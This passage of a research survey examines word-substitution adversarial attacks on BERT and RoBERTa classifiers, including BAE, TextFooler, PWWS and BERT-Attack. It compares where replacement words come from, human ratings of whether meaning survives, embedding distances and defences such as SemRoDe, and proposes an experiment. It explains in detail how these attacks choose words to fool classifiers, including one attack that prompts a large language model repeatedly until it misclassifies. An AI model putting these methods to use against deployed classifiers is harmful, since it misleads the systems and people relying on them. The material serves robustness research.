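Garg and Ramakrishnan illustrate the problem with "the food was good". BAE masks "good" and uses a language model to predict words that fit "the food was [MASK]". Masking "bad" in "the food was bad" produces the same input, so the model computes the same probabilities for both sentences, with no information about the word being replaced.

Training gives it no reason to prefer synonyms either. Suppose, for illustration, that in the pre-training text this gap contains "good" 30% of the time, "great" 15%, "bad" 10% and "tasty" 5%. If $q(w)$ is the true frequency of word $w$ in the gap, the average training loss is

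$$-\sum_w q(w) \log P(w \mid \text{text})$$

and it is smallest when $P(w \mid \text{text}) = q(w)$ for every word. A well-trained model therefore ranks "bad" above "tasty" as a replacement for "good". Meaning enters only through the frequencies, so BERT has the same difficulty with opposites as GloVe.

Leaving the word visible helps less than one might expect. In pre-training, a visible token at a position that BERT has to predict is equally often the original or a random insertion. Suppose the visible token is $v$ and the correct answer is some other word $w$. Then $v$ must be a random insertion, and that is equally likely whatever $w$ is. It follows that

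$$P(w \mid \text{text}, v) \propto q(w) \qquad \text{for all } w \neq v$$

If the word "good" is left visible, a perfectly trained model would rank it first and rank all other words as it does when "good" is masked, with "bad" still above "tasty". In real models, the visible word also raises the rank of related words, including antonyms. *BERT-ATTACK* uses a dictionary to remove antonyms in sentiment tasks but leaves them in for other tasks. According to its conclusion, some candidates are antonyms or irrelevant words.

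In BAE, "bad" also passes the part-of-speech filter, since it is an adjective like "good", so only the sentence encoder could reject it. Chiang and Lee tested that encoder on news items that TextFooler had attacked. They replaced one to ten words at the attacked positions with words of a single type, such as synonyms, antonyms or random words, and measured the similarity to the original. The encoder's scores depend mainly on how many words two texts share. Antonyms scored about the same as synonyms. Even with random common words in up to ten positions, the average similarity stayed above roughly 0.80, while attacks often set the threshold near 0.85 or lower.

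### How many candidates are synonyms

Chiang and Lee also checked the candidates against WordNet. They started with 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on a BERT classifier trained on AG News, a set of news items with four topic labels. The attacks had swapped 26,600 words. A program identified the sense of each original word in its sentence, and about 20% of the replacements were synonyms in that sense. Another 75% were synonyms in some other sense, as when a scientist "who analyzed his blood" became a scientist "who analyzed his lineage". About 4% were different forms of the same word. Automatic sense detection makes errors, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 20% and 75% is wide.

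For the other sources, 30 candidates were collected for each word that TextFooler had changed in AG News texts. The table gives the average number of each type among the 30.

| Source of candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, other sense | Antonym | Form of the same word | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted neighbours | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word masked | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
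| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

With the word masked, BERT's lists contain almost as many antonyms as synonyms of the right sense. Showing BERT the word raises the number of synonyms, antonyms and word forms alike. (Chiang and Lee attribute masking to BERT-Attack and the visible word to BAE, the reverse of what the two original papers describe. The counts depend only on the method.)

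In every list, more than 90% of the words fall under "other". Chiang and Lee regard most of these words as unrelated and unusable, but they did not ask human judges, and WordNet is a strict test because a word can suit a sentence without being a listed synonym. Their examples from TextFooler support their view, including one in which an attack changed "manned rocket" in a news item to "desolate bomb".

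Requiring a minimum cosine similarity between counter-fitted word embeddings removes some bad candidates. Chiang and Lee measured how well this similarity separates synonyms of the right sense from each other type of replacement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.98 against antonyms, which counter-fitting is designed to separate from synonyms, and 0.90 or more against random words, but only 0.63 against synonyms of the wrong sense. Against other forms of the same word it scored 0.43, because "recommends" lies closer to "recommend" than most true synonyms do.

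Raising the threshold therefore favours changes of grammatical form. A stricter version of TextFooler, with a word threshold of 0.9 and a sentence threshold of 0.98, often made such changes even though it also ran a grammar checker, LanguageTool. When Chiang and Lee broke an average of 4.37 verb forms per sentence in 1,039 correct sentences, the checker reported an average of only 0.97 errors per sentence.

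### Human ratings of single substitutions

Hauser and colleagues asked people whether attacked texts kept their meaning. They fine-tuned BERT classifiers on AG News and on positive and negative Yelp business reviews of fewer than 80 words, reaching 94.6% and 97.3% accuracy, respectively. They then ran each attack against the classifiers on 1,000 test texts from each dataset.

For each attack, the researchers drew 100 pairs of original and replacement words from the results. They drew another 100 pairs to show raters in context, inside an 11-word stretch of text with the change highlighted. Crowdworkers in the United States and the United Kingdom rated how strongly they agreed that the change preserves the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), with 5 meaning "somewhat agree". Ten workers rated each pair shown without context, and five rated each pair shown in context.

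| Attack | Success, AG News | Success, Yelp | Mean rating, words alone | Mean rating, in context | Rated above 5, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 90.5% | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 65.0% | 92.2% | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.4% | 93.5% | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 31.5% | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

The ratings varied with the source of each attack's candidate words. TextFooler, which takes its candidates from counter-fitted vectors, was rated highest. PWWS matched it when raters saw only the word pairs but fell behind when they also saw the context, which may be because most of its synonyms belong to the wrong sense of the word. BAE was rated lowest, although it had the strictest sentence-similarity threshold.

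Most successful attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every swap in it is valid. They estimated the share of valid attacks as

$$p(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_{i} p(i)\, p_{\text{swap}}^{\,i}$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that change $i$ words and $p_{\text{swap}}$ the share of single swaps that raters accept. If raters accept 24% of swaps, an attack with one swap is valid 24% of the time, one with two swaps 5.8% and one with three 1.4%. With a required rating of 5, the estimate came to about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. Between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks therefore failed to preserve the meaning.

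The formula estimates these percentages from ratings of single swaps, not whole texts, and assumes that swaps in the same text are independent. If acceptable swaps cluster in the same texts, more attacks are valid than the formula predicts. Hauser and colleagues expect that fewer are. People probably judge a text with several changes more harshly than its single changes, and three of the attacks choose the last swap for sentence similarity, so it tends to be milder than the earlier ones. The ratings of single swaps do not depend on the independence assumption, and even for TextFooler, about three quarters of the swaps were not rated acceptable.

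### What happens under a common filter

The four attacks use different filters, so their success rates are hard to compare. Hauser and colleagues therefore applied TextFooler's threshold to the other three, requiring each replacement word to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original in the counter-fitted embedding space. On AG News, success fell from 65.0% to 16.4% for PWWS, from 79.4% to 20.7% for BERT-Attack and from 14.3% to 0.3% for BAE. The drops on Yelp were also large, for example from 93.5% to 49.5% for BERT-Attack. Most of these attacks' successes had depended on words that TextFooler's threshold excludes.

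Correcting TextFooler's sentence filter so that it always compares with the original text, with the thresholds unchanged, cut the attack's success rate from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. Removing the uncorrected filter had raised the success rate only to 88.8% and 91.4%, so that filter had blocked few attacks. With the corrected filter, a word threshold of 0.8 and a sentence threshold of 0.90, the success rate fell to 7.5% and 11.1%.

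Hauser and colleagues conclude that BERT is much more robust than the literature on attacks suggests. However, the low attack success rates at strict similarity thresholds don't measure how many attacks are valid. Raters were more likely to accept swaps with high word and sentence similarity scores, but they also accepted some with low scores, which a strict filter discards. A strict filter also keeps the ungrammatical word forms that Chiang and Lee describe.

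### Rare words and random masks

Hauser and colleagues also counted how often the words occur in the classifiers' training texts. The table gives the median count.

| Attack | AG News, original word | AG News, attack word | Yelp, original word | Yelp, attack word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 736 | 18 | 4,240 | 19 |
| PWWS | 889 | 24 | 5,715 | 13 |
| BERT-Attack | 585 | 344 | 4,521 | 3,398 |
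| BAE | 617 | 4 | 4,601 | 44 |

Three of the attacks replace common words with words that rarely appear in the classifier's fine-tuning data. Hauser and colleagues suggest that BERT-Attack differs because its weak filters allow more replacements, so it can find a damaging word that is also common. Words that are rare in the fine-tuning data are not necessarily rare in the pre-training data, and the layout of BERT's embedding table mostly reflects pre-training. BAE's replacements are single tokens in BERT's vocabulary, whereas a rare word from WordNet may split into several tokens.

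The attack words also tend to be most typical of a wrong label, so even a classifier that only counts words would make mistakes on such texts. On AG News, between 53% and 67% of the original words had their highest relative frequency under the correct label, but only 9% to 25% of the attack words did. AG News has four labels, so a word unrelated to the topic would meet this criterion about 25% of the time. On Yelp, where chance is 50%, the share fell from 73–76% for the original words to 34–45% for the attack words.

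Another test replaced random tokens of the attacked texts with [MASK]. The classifier had some extra training on altered texts, and TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack all had to respect the minimum cosine of 0.5. Masking 5% of the tokens restored the correct label in 63% of the successful attacks on AG News and 59% on Yelp, while accuracy on unaltered texts fell by one to two percentage points. Masking 30% restored the label in only 50% of the AG News attacks and lowered accuracy on unaltered texts to 76%. The attacks stop as soon as the label changes, so many of their texts may lie just past the classifier's boundary, where a small change can push them back.

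Swapping words worked better as a defence than masking them. Hauser and colleagues first trained the classifier on texts in which they had replaced important words with counter-fitted neighbours, favouring the more distant ones. This cut TextFooler's success rate to 52.4% on AG News and 29.8% on Yelp. They then classified eight versions of each incoming text, each with 40% of the words other than stop words swapped at random for such neighbours, and added up the scores. All three attacks they tested against this defence succeeded less than 5% of the time. But the attackers could not query the complete system, so an attack designed against it might do better.

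### Why the attacks' own evaluations look better

All four original papers report favourable human evaluations. Ren and colleagues say that PWWS preserves meaning well and that people hardly notice the changes. Jin and colleagues had two native speakers per task label the texts, rate their grammar and judge whether each altered text was similar to its original. They report good results on all three. The other two papers give figures for what their judges measured.

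Garg and Ramakrishnan mixed original and attacked texts and asked three annotators for the sentiment of each. Across three datasets, the annotators were right for 90–96% of the originals, 84–85% of the texts attacked by BAE and 79–83% of those attacked by TextFooler. Hauser and colleagues found the reverse order for the two attacks. The annotators also rated BAE's texts as more natural than TextFooler's. A masked model's fill-ins suit their context, so they read naturally, but Garg and Ramakrishnan did not ask whether they meant the same as the original words.

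For BERT-Attack, three annotators labelled 100 original and 100 attacked texts from each of two datasets. On IMDb film reviews, their accuracy was 91% for the originals and 85% for the attacked texts, and the average score for meaning fell only from 4.1 to 3.9. On MNLI, a textual entailment dataset where a single word can decide the answer, their accuracy fell from 90% to 70%, which suggests that the substitutions often misled people as well as models.

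Length explains part of the gap. BERT-Attack changes about 4% of the words in IMDb reviews, which average 215 words, and a reader can get the sentiment from the rest. In AG News it changes 15% of a 43-word text. Hauser and colleagues argue that judges who compare two long, nearly identical texts tend to call them similar without examining the details, so the researchers highlighted the change. The wording of the question also matters. In their first trial, many workers accepted "good" and "bad" as a swap that preserves the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentences, so the researchers added a note explaining that the question was about meaning.

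The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Most of BAE's and BERT-Attack's sentiment examples qualify as adversarial if they only have to keep their correct label, but not if they have to keep their meaning. For example, in a film review ending "i highly recommend it", BERT-Attack changed "highly" to "inordinately", which made the classifier switch to "negative". The new sentence is odd and means something slightly different, but a reader would still call the review positive.

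### Candidates and filters in 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks differ from earlier ones more in how they search than in which replacement words they consider. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* takes synonyms from WordNet, as PWWS does, and tests each one against the classifier. *Breaking BERT* (the 2025 paper on attacking a tweet classifier, not the 2021 paper on finding names) gets synonyms from Datamuse, an online word-finding service, and requires them to have the same part of speech as the original word.

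Attacks still commonly use counter-fitted vectors ten years after their publication. *PivotAttack* (2026) takes a word's nearest neighbours among these vectors, keeps the one that leaves the sentence vector most similar to the original, and skips texts in which too many words have changed. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026), which attacks models that combine images and text, accepts every word whose counter-fitted vector has a cosine similarity to the original word's vector above a set minimum. It uses BERT-Attack's predictions only for words with no counter-fitted vector, on the grounds that a masked model's proposals can conflict with the original meaning.

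Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, combine counter-fitted vectors with masking. Their attack hides the word to be replaced, estimates a vector for the gap from up to four words on each side, and takes the words whose vectors are nearest to that estimate. It doesn't use the original word to choose replacements, so counter-fitting no longer keeps out that word's antonyms. It also doesn't filter replacements by similarity or part of speech. In its best case, the attack cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE cut it to 27.6%, but it changed almost twice as many words as BAE.

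Other recent papers define the constraint in general terms. *SEP-Attack* (2026) replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with synonyms and limits the distance between the two texts. *LBA* (2026) includes similarity and fluency in the score the attack tries to maximise within a fixed number of queries to the classifier.

A newer kind of attack takes its candidate words from the language model it targets. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) compares its method with an earlier one that instructs a large language model to replace words with synonyms and keep the meaning. The same model then classifies the result, and the procedure repeats until the model misclassifies the text, up to twenty times. No embedding space limits the choice of words, and whether the meaning survives depends on how well the model follows the instruction.

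## How far attack words lie from the words they replace

The distance between an original word and its attack word means little without three other distances from the same original word for comparison: to its nearest neighbour, to a random word, and to a special token such as [MASK]. No published study appears to report all four for one model and one attack, and none appears to measure these distances for attacks on a masked language model's own fill-in predictions. Existing measurements are partial, mostly come from attacks on classifiers, and mostly use word vectors from outside the attacked model.

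### Human-written and automatic substitutions

*Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022) gives the most detailed figures. It uses data from an earlier experiment in which 43 crowdworkers changed words in IMDb film reviews to mislead a RoBERTa sentiment classifier. Highlighting showed the workers how much the classifier's confidence would change if they deleted each word. Four automatic attacks were run on the same reviews: TextFooler, BAE, Genetic and SememePSO. Genetic evolves a population of altered texts, using counter-fitted neighbours as replacements, while SememePSO finds replacements through units of meaning listed in the lexicon HowNet. The analysis covers only texts whose sentiment other crowdworkers judged unchanged.

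Mozes and colleagues computed the cosine distance, $1-\cos(u,v)$, between each attack word and the word it replaced, using both counter-fitted vectors and ordinary GloVe vectors. They also took the natural logarithm of each word's frequency in the classifier's training texts and subtracted the attack word's value from the original word's. The table gives the means for successful texts (those that changed the label) before the slash and for unsuccessful texts after it.

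| Source of attack words | Distance, counter-fitted | Distance, GloVe | Drop in log frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.52 / 0.44 | 0.49 / 0.45 | 0.5 / 0.6 |
| TextFooler | 0.58 / 0.53 | 0.57 / 0.52 | 2.5 / 2.5 |
| Genetic | 0.44 / 0.44 | 0.45 / 0.44 | 1.4 / 1.5 |
| BAE | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.73 / 0.71 | 1.9 / 2.0 |
| SememePSO | 0.66 / no failures | 0.64 / no failures | 2.4 / no failures |

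People and programs both tend to replace words with rarer ones, but to very different degrees. TextFooler's drop of 2.5 means that the original word is typically about 12 times as frequent as its replacement. The crowdworkers' overall mean drop of 0.6 corresponds to a factor of about 1.8. The drop is almost the same in successful and unsuccessful texts, and an analysis of variance found no effect of success.

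Successful and unsuccessful substitutions differ only slightly in distance. The gap is largest for the crowdworkers, at 0.08 in the counter-fitted space, less than half the standard deviation of 0.19. It is 0.01 for BAE and zero for Genetic. Mozes and colleagues report a significant effect of success across all attacks ($p < 0.001$), but with about 6,100 word pairs even a small difference reaches significance. Their follow-up test pools the attacks, which widens the gap because SememePSO contributes distant pairs to the successful group and none to the unsuccessful one. Success is also judged per review, so a swap that had no effect counts as successful if another swap in the same review changed the label.

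TextFooler's mean distance of 0.57 is higher than its own rule should allow. The published rule requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original word, and later runs often use 0.5, so no distance should exceed 0.3 or 0.5 respectively. Either the attack ran with a looser threshold or its vectors differed from those that Mozes and colleagues used for measurement. The most distant TextFooler pairs include "story" with "escudos" and "door" with "fatma", which a sensible synonym filter would reject. The averages are also uncertain because some words lacked counter-fitted vectors, which left about 42% of BAE's pairs without a distance, compared with 17% to 24% for the other sources.

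Words that are close together do not always have similar meanings either. "Positive" and "negative" are among SememePSO's five closest pairs, although counter-fitting is supposed to push opposites apart.

Distances between whole texts show a different pattern from distances between words. In the Universal Sentence Encoder's space, successful BAE texts lay 0.022 from their originals on average and unsuccessful ones 0.056, compared with 0.034 and 0.076 for Genetic. This is probably because automatic attacks stop when the label changes, so failed attempts accumulate more swaps. The crowdworkers' successful texts again lay slightly farther away than their unsuccessful ones, at 0.043 against 0.031.

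The crowdworkers' success also had a correlation of 0.26 with the average saliency of the words they replaced, meaning how much the model's confidence changes when a word is removed. They used more emotional words than most of the programs did. A sentiment lexicon contained 20.7% of their attack words, compared with 14.2% of TextFooler's and 4.3% of BAE's.

### Distance that the filter imposes

An attack's average distance depends partly on its own rules for which substitutions are allowed. *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, a 2022 paper on a defence, defines a word's synonyms as at most its $k$ nearest words within a fixed Euclidean distance in counter-fitted GloVe. Every attack word under that definition is close to the original in that space, even if fooling the classifier would have taken a more distant word. Requiring a minimum cosine similarity has the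 same effect, as *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) points out. When all vectors have length one, a minimum cosine of 0.9 is equivalent to a maximum Euclidean distance of 0.45, and a minimum of 0.7 to a maximum of 0.77.

The distance an attack needs is a different quantity. For position $i$ in text $x$, with original word $w_i$, it is the distance to the closest vocabulary entry that changes the label:

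$$d_{\text{need}}(x,i) = \min\{\, d(w_i,v) : v \in V,\; F(x_{i \to v}) \neq F(x) \,\}$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary and $x_{i \to v}$ is the text with $v$ in position $i$. An ordinary attack does not find this minimum, because it selects the most damaging word on its list even when a closer one would also work.

*Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to separating the two. The researchers attacked BERT classifiers for film reviews and for SNLI, a textual entailment dataset. For each word, they took the 50 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted GloVe and removed those that broke the rules. They then went through the positions in random order and tried one replacement at each, either the closest remaining word, the farthest or a random one. The attack kept the replacement if it moved the classifier towards an error and stopped when the label changed.

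The tight rules required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the original word and its replacement, a score of at least 0.9 on BERTScore (a measure of sentence similarity based on BERT) and the same part of speech. The relaxed rules lowered both thresholds to 0.7. A third setting removed the rules but kept the limit of 50 neighbours. The last column of the table shows results for a greedy search, which queries the classifier about many candidates and picks the most damaging one.

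| Dataset and rules | Closest | Random | Farthest | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, tight | 11.1% | 11.5% | 12.3% | 20.6% |
| Film reviews, relaxed | 27.0% | 33.6% | 36.1% | 84.6% |
| Film reviews, none | 55.5% | 68.3% | 78.3% | 100% |
| SNLI, tight | 7.9% | 10.1% | 11.6% | 19.9% |
| SNLI, relaxed | 32.0% | 47.3% | 57.2% | 89.1% |
| SNLI, none | 58.0% | 70.0% | 81.0% | 100% |

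Within each row, where the candidate source is the same, replacements farther from the original word in the counter-fitted space fool the classifier more often than closer ones. But without the rules, even the closest replacements changed the label in more than half of the texts. Those texts had many words replaced, about 30% in the film reviews, so many close substitutions can together change the label.

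Under the tight rules, the three choices differ little because most words have no permitted replacement. A word in this space has on average 0.72 neighbours at a cosine similarity of 0.9 or more. Among words with at least one such neighbour, the average is 2.63. The ratio of these averages implies that only about 27% of words have any such neighbour, even before the other two rules apply.

The greedy search did far better than the farthest-word rule with the same lists. Without rules, it fooled the film-review classifier every time while changing 9.2% of the words, compared with 27.1% for the farthest-word attack, but it needed about 1,100 queries per text instead of 11. Choosing the right word and position therefore mattered much more than choosing a distant word. When Berger and colleagues instead let the attack keep sampling at random from the 50 neighbours, it succeeded on 98.7% of the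 reviews with only about 16 queries, though it changed 37.5% of the words.

None of these are distances in BERT's own embedding table. The success rates also include swaps that change the meaning, which is a serious limitation because Hauser and colleagues estimate that 96–99% of the attacks they analysed do so.

### A word swap compared with a small perturbation

Adversarial training, a common defence, involves a much smaller kind of change. It adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the input embeddings $X$, chooses the $\delta$ that hurts the classifier most, and trains the classifier's parameters $\theta$ to give the right label $y$ anyway:

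$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \leq \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\bigl(f_\theta(X+\delta), y\bigr)$$

The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the perturbation small. *FreeLB* (2019), which introduced a widely used version of this training, justifies the limit as a way to preserve meaning. It also argues that an attacker who can move embeddings freely is strictly stronger than one who can only change text, since most points in the space correspond to no word. That is true when there is no limit, but a replacement word may lie outside the region that $\epsilon$ permits, in which case the training never covers it.

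Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *SemRoDe*, argue that attack words normally lie far from the words they replace. Replacing $w$ with $w'$ adds the fixed vector $e(w') - e(w)$ at one position, and the size of this vector depends on the pair of words. They give 0.5 as the usual perturbation size in adversarial training and call it small in comparison. Word-level attacks have no such limit because they constrain the similarity of the texts instead.

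How far $\delta$ can move a single token depends on how its total length is spread across the text. If $\delta$ has a total length of 0.5 and is spread evenly over 25 tokens, each token moves by $0.5/\sqrt{25} = 0.1$. A word swap leaves 24 tokens in place and moves one to another row of the embedding table. If the whole 0.5 went to that one token, it could reach another word in at least some cases. For BERT-tiny, Zhang and colleagues put a change of 0.001 to 0.002 per coordinate at 3–7% of the nearest token swap. That swap therefore moves no coordinate by more than about 0.03, which in 128 dimensions is a Euclidean distance of at most about 0.34.

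Removing the limit is one possible remedy. FreeLB++, the version in *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021), does this and lets the perturbation grow with the number of steps. Formento and colleagues instead train on complete word swaps. They run an existing attack on the classifier to alter 10% of the training texts, then add a penalty for the difference between original and altered texts at the classifier's output features:

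$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{base}} + \lambda \,\bigl\lVert \mathbb{E}[\varphi(h)] - \mathbb{E}[\varphi(h')] \bigr\rVert^2$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. In the second, $h$ and $h'$ are the feature vectors of the original and altered texts, $\varphi$ is a transformation of those vectors, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty, called maximum mean discrepancy, compares the two groups as wholes rather than pairing each text with its altered version. The table shows the resulting accuracy of BERT on film reviews, first on unaltered texts and then under four attacks. TextBugger, the only new one, takes candidates from GloVe and can also misspell words.

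| Training | Unaltered | PWWS | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.0% | 21.2% | 32.6% | 13.8% | 5.8% |
| FreeLB++ | 84.2% | 26.6% | 32.4% | 16.4% | 3.8% |
| TextFooler texts added to the data | 85.6% | 21.0% | 31.6% | 11.8% | 4.0% |
| SemRoDe with PWWS texts | 86.0% | 37.0% | 45.8% | 38.2% | 28.2% |
| SemRoDe with TextFooler texts | 85.8% | 37.8% | 44.6% | 39.0% | 28.6% |

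SemRoDe improved accuracy under every attack with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered texts, though the classifier still misclassified more than half of the attacked reviews. Simply adding the altered texts to the training data did not help. The gains were larger with RoBERTa, whose accuracy under TextFooler rose from 12.0% to 54.8%. Results also depended on the type of penalty. When Formento and colleagues used a plain Euclidean distance instead, accuracy under TextFooler fell to 8.0%, below that of standard training.

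They also report that original and attacked texts form separate clusters at the output before this training. Some of that separation comes from how the texts were selected, because an attack keeps changes that lower the classifier's confidence. The separation is not evidence that the attack words were unusually far from the originals at the input.

### Different spaces propose different words

SemRoDe's protection extended to attacks that draw on quite different replacements. To measure how different, Formento and colleagues compared the candidate lists that each source gives for the same word. They used the Jaccard index, the number of words on both lists divided by the number on either:

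$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

| Pair of sources | Mean overlap | Highest overlap for any word |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted and WordNet | 1.6% | 23.4% |
| WordNet and BERT's predictions | 2.0% | 11.3% |
| WordNet and GloVe | 2.4% | 22% |
| Counter-fitted and BERT's predictions | 3.6% | 38% |
| BERT's predictions and GloVe | 9.0% | 81.8% |
| Counter-fitted and GloVe | 10.4% | 73% |

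Two 50-word lists with an overlap of 3.6% share three or four words. The low figures for WordNet partly reflect its short lists. In *SemAttack*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022) found an average of only 2.4 usable WordNet synonyms per word, so even a 50-word list containing all of them would score under 5%. Vocabulary size explains less of the difference between counter-fitted vectors and GloVe, since GloVe covers 96% of the counter-fitted vocabulary.

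A word that is near under one definition of distance is usually not near under another, and the average distance in one embedding space does not predict the average in another.

### What searches pick without a word list

Some attacks can choose any entry in the vocabulary. HotFlip, an attack from 2017, uses the gradient of the classifier's loss $L$ to estimate how much each replacement would increase it:

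$$\Delta L \approx \bigl(e(w') - e(w)\bigr) \cdot \nabla_{e(w)} L = \lVert e(w') - e(w) \rVert \, \lVert \nabla_{e(w)} L \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is now the angle between the step and the gradient. Among candidates in the same direction, one twice as far away gets twice the estimated gain. The estimate therefore favours distant words by construction, although it is least reliable for long steps, over which the gradient can change. If HotFlip's attack words turned out to be far from the originals, that alone would not show that the classifier required such a distance.

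Wang and colleagues compared HotFlip with their own attack, SemAttack, which can limit substitutions to a few words close to the original in BERT's contextual space. To find these words, they ran up to 100 Wikipedia sentences for each of 22,271 words through BERT, which gave about 2.2 million vectors. For a word in a given sentence, they took the 700 nearest vectors and kept the words that occurred more than eight times among them. That left 4.5 candidates per word on average. The candidates for "experienced" include "encountered" when it is a verb and "skilled" when it is an adjective.

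Against a BERT classifier that assigns one to five stars to Yelp reviews, HotFlip succeeded in 71.5% of cases and changed 14.9% of the words. SemAttack succeeded in 91.3% with these few contextual neighbours and changed 4.7%. On SNLI the success rates were 83.3% and 90.2%, and HotFlip again changed more words. The two attacks also search differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the word list. It does show that words from BERT's own neighbourhoods are enough to mislead BERT. (The Yelp task is an easy target, since any change in the number of stars counts and the classifier was right only 70.6% of the time to begin with.)

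Formento and colleagues give an example in which an unrestricted search reaches a special token. They ran FreeLB++ for about 30 large steps from a news item about Tiger Woods, then converted each vector to the nearest vocabulary entry. In "Next up could be his No. 1 ranking", [SEP] replaced "Next", and "could be" became "xiao ko". They use the example to show why unlimited perturbations make poor training data. One text is not enough to establish how often such searches end at special tokens, and an attack that edits ordinary text would normally exclude those tokens.

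Recent work on unrestricted search mostly concerns models that predict the next token. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) examined prompts that a gradient search had built to produce the same continuations as ordinary ones. Nouns were the most common tokens in these prompts, but the most influential tokens were most often punctuation. In the two models whose training data they could inspect, the optimised prompts also used rarer tokens than ordinary prompts did. For one of these models, Pythia-1.4B, the optimised prompts scored 0.93 on a scale where 1 means all tokens occur equally often, against 0.80 for ordinary prompts. They suggest that little-trained tokens give the search a stronger signal.

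That is consistent with TextFooler and BAE choosing rare words, but the tasks differ. Here the search replaces the whole prompt to reproduce a model's normal behaviour, and it doesn't have to keep any of the original wording. The related method AutoPrompt does work on BERT, but it adds trigger tokens to an input to improve performance and leaves the original words in place.

### The four distances side by side

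The table below sets out the partial measurements. Its rows use different vectors and formulas, so their values do not form a ranking.

| Distance from a word to | Model or vectors | Measure | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crowdworker's attack word, successful text | Counter-fitted; attack on RoBERTa | Mean cosine distance | 0.52 | Mozes and colleagues |
| BAE's attack word, successful text | Counter-fitted; attack on RoBERTa | Mean cosine distance | 0.70 | Mozes and colleagues |
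| BAE's attack word, successful text | GloVe; attack on RoBERTa | Mean cosine distance | 0.73 | Mozes and colleagues |
| Its nearest neighbour | Counter-fitted | Cosine distance | Above 0.1 for about 73% of words | Calculated from Berger and colleagues |
| Its nearest neighbour | BERT-tiny, input embeddings | Largest coordinate difference | About 0.03 for the closest pair of tokens | Calculated from Zhang and colleagues |
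| A random word | BERT or RoBERTa | | No published figure known | |
| A special token | BERT or RoBERTa | | No published figure known | |

Only the counter-fitted rows allow even a rough comparison. About a quarter of the words in that space have a neighbour within 0.1, while attack words in all five sources lie on average 0.44 to 0.70 from the words they replace, so attacks often skip closer words. These rows, too, lack a random-word baseline. Chiang and Lee found that cosine similarity separates true synonyms from random words fairly well, which suggests that random words lie farther out than synonyms but does not show that attack words lie between the two.

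### A protocol for the missing comparison

A single experiment on one fine-tuned classifier could measure all four distances. It would look up each original word $w$ and its attack word $a$ in that classifier's own embedding table, then measure the distance from $w$ to $a$, to the nearest other word, to a large sample of random words and to each special token. It would keep the special tokens separate because averaging [MASK] with [PAD] would mix one of the best-trained entries with one of the least trained.

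The random words need to resemble the attack word in three respects.

- **Frequency.** A uniform draw from the vocabulary gives mostly rare words, while a draw from running text gives mostly common ones. Rare words tend to lie in sparser regions. Suppose that an attack word lies 1.4 from the original and common random words average 1.2. It looks remote, but if equally rare random words also average 1.4, its rarity explains the whole difference. The frequencies should come from pre-training text as far as possible, because that text largely determines the table's layout.
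- **Part of speech.** Attacks such as TextFooler replace adjectives with adjectives, so a baseline full of names and verbs would not show what the attack adds.
- **Token count.** A word that splits into pieces has no single row in the table. It also shifts every later word to a new position, which changes those words' position vectors. The simplest solution is to compare only words that are single tokens and to report how many pairs this excludes.

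For each pair, the experiment can then report the share of matched words that lie closer to the original than the attack word does:

$$\rho(w,a) = \frac{|\{\, v \in M(a) : d(w,v) < d(w,a) \,\}|}{|M(a)|}$$

$M(a)$ is the set of words that match $a$ in the three respects. A share near 0 means that the attack word is unusually close to the word it replaces, 0.5 means that its distance is ordinary, and a share near 1 means that it is unusually far. This share is easier to interpret than a raw distance in an anisotropic space. Repeating the calculation with Euclidean distance and at several layers would show whether the result depends on the distance measure or the layer. For contextual embeddings, every replacement has to be run through the model in the same sentence.

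To separate the filter's effect from the classifier's, the experimenters would run the same attack with no similarity rule and with several thresholds. They would also estimate $d_{\text{need}}$ by trying replacements from closest to farthest until the label changes. Testing all 30,522 entries in BERT's vocabulary at each position of a ten-word sentence takes about 305,000 runs, so a complete test is practical only for a modest sample of texts. The experimenters should also run the matched random words through the classifier. If those words change the label as often as attack words at the same distance, there is nothing special about the attack words. Human judges would have to rate whether each substitution keeps the meaning, so that the results for those that do can be reported separately.

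To test attacks on fill-in predictions, experimenters would keep [MASK] in place, replace another word and record whether the model's top prediction changes. The replacement must also leave the correct answer unchanged, as when "situated" replaces "located" in "Munich is located in [MASK]".

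## Why some substitutions change the prediction and others do not

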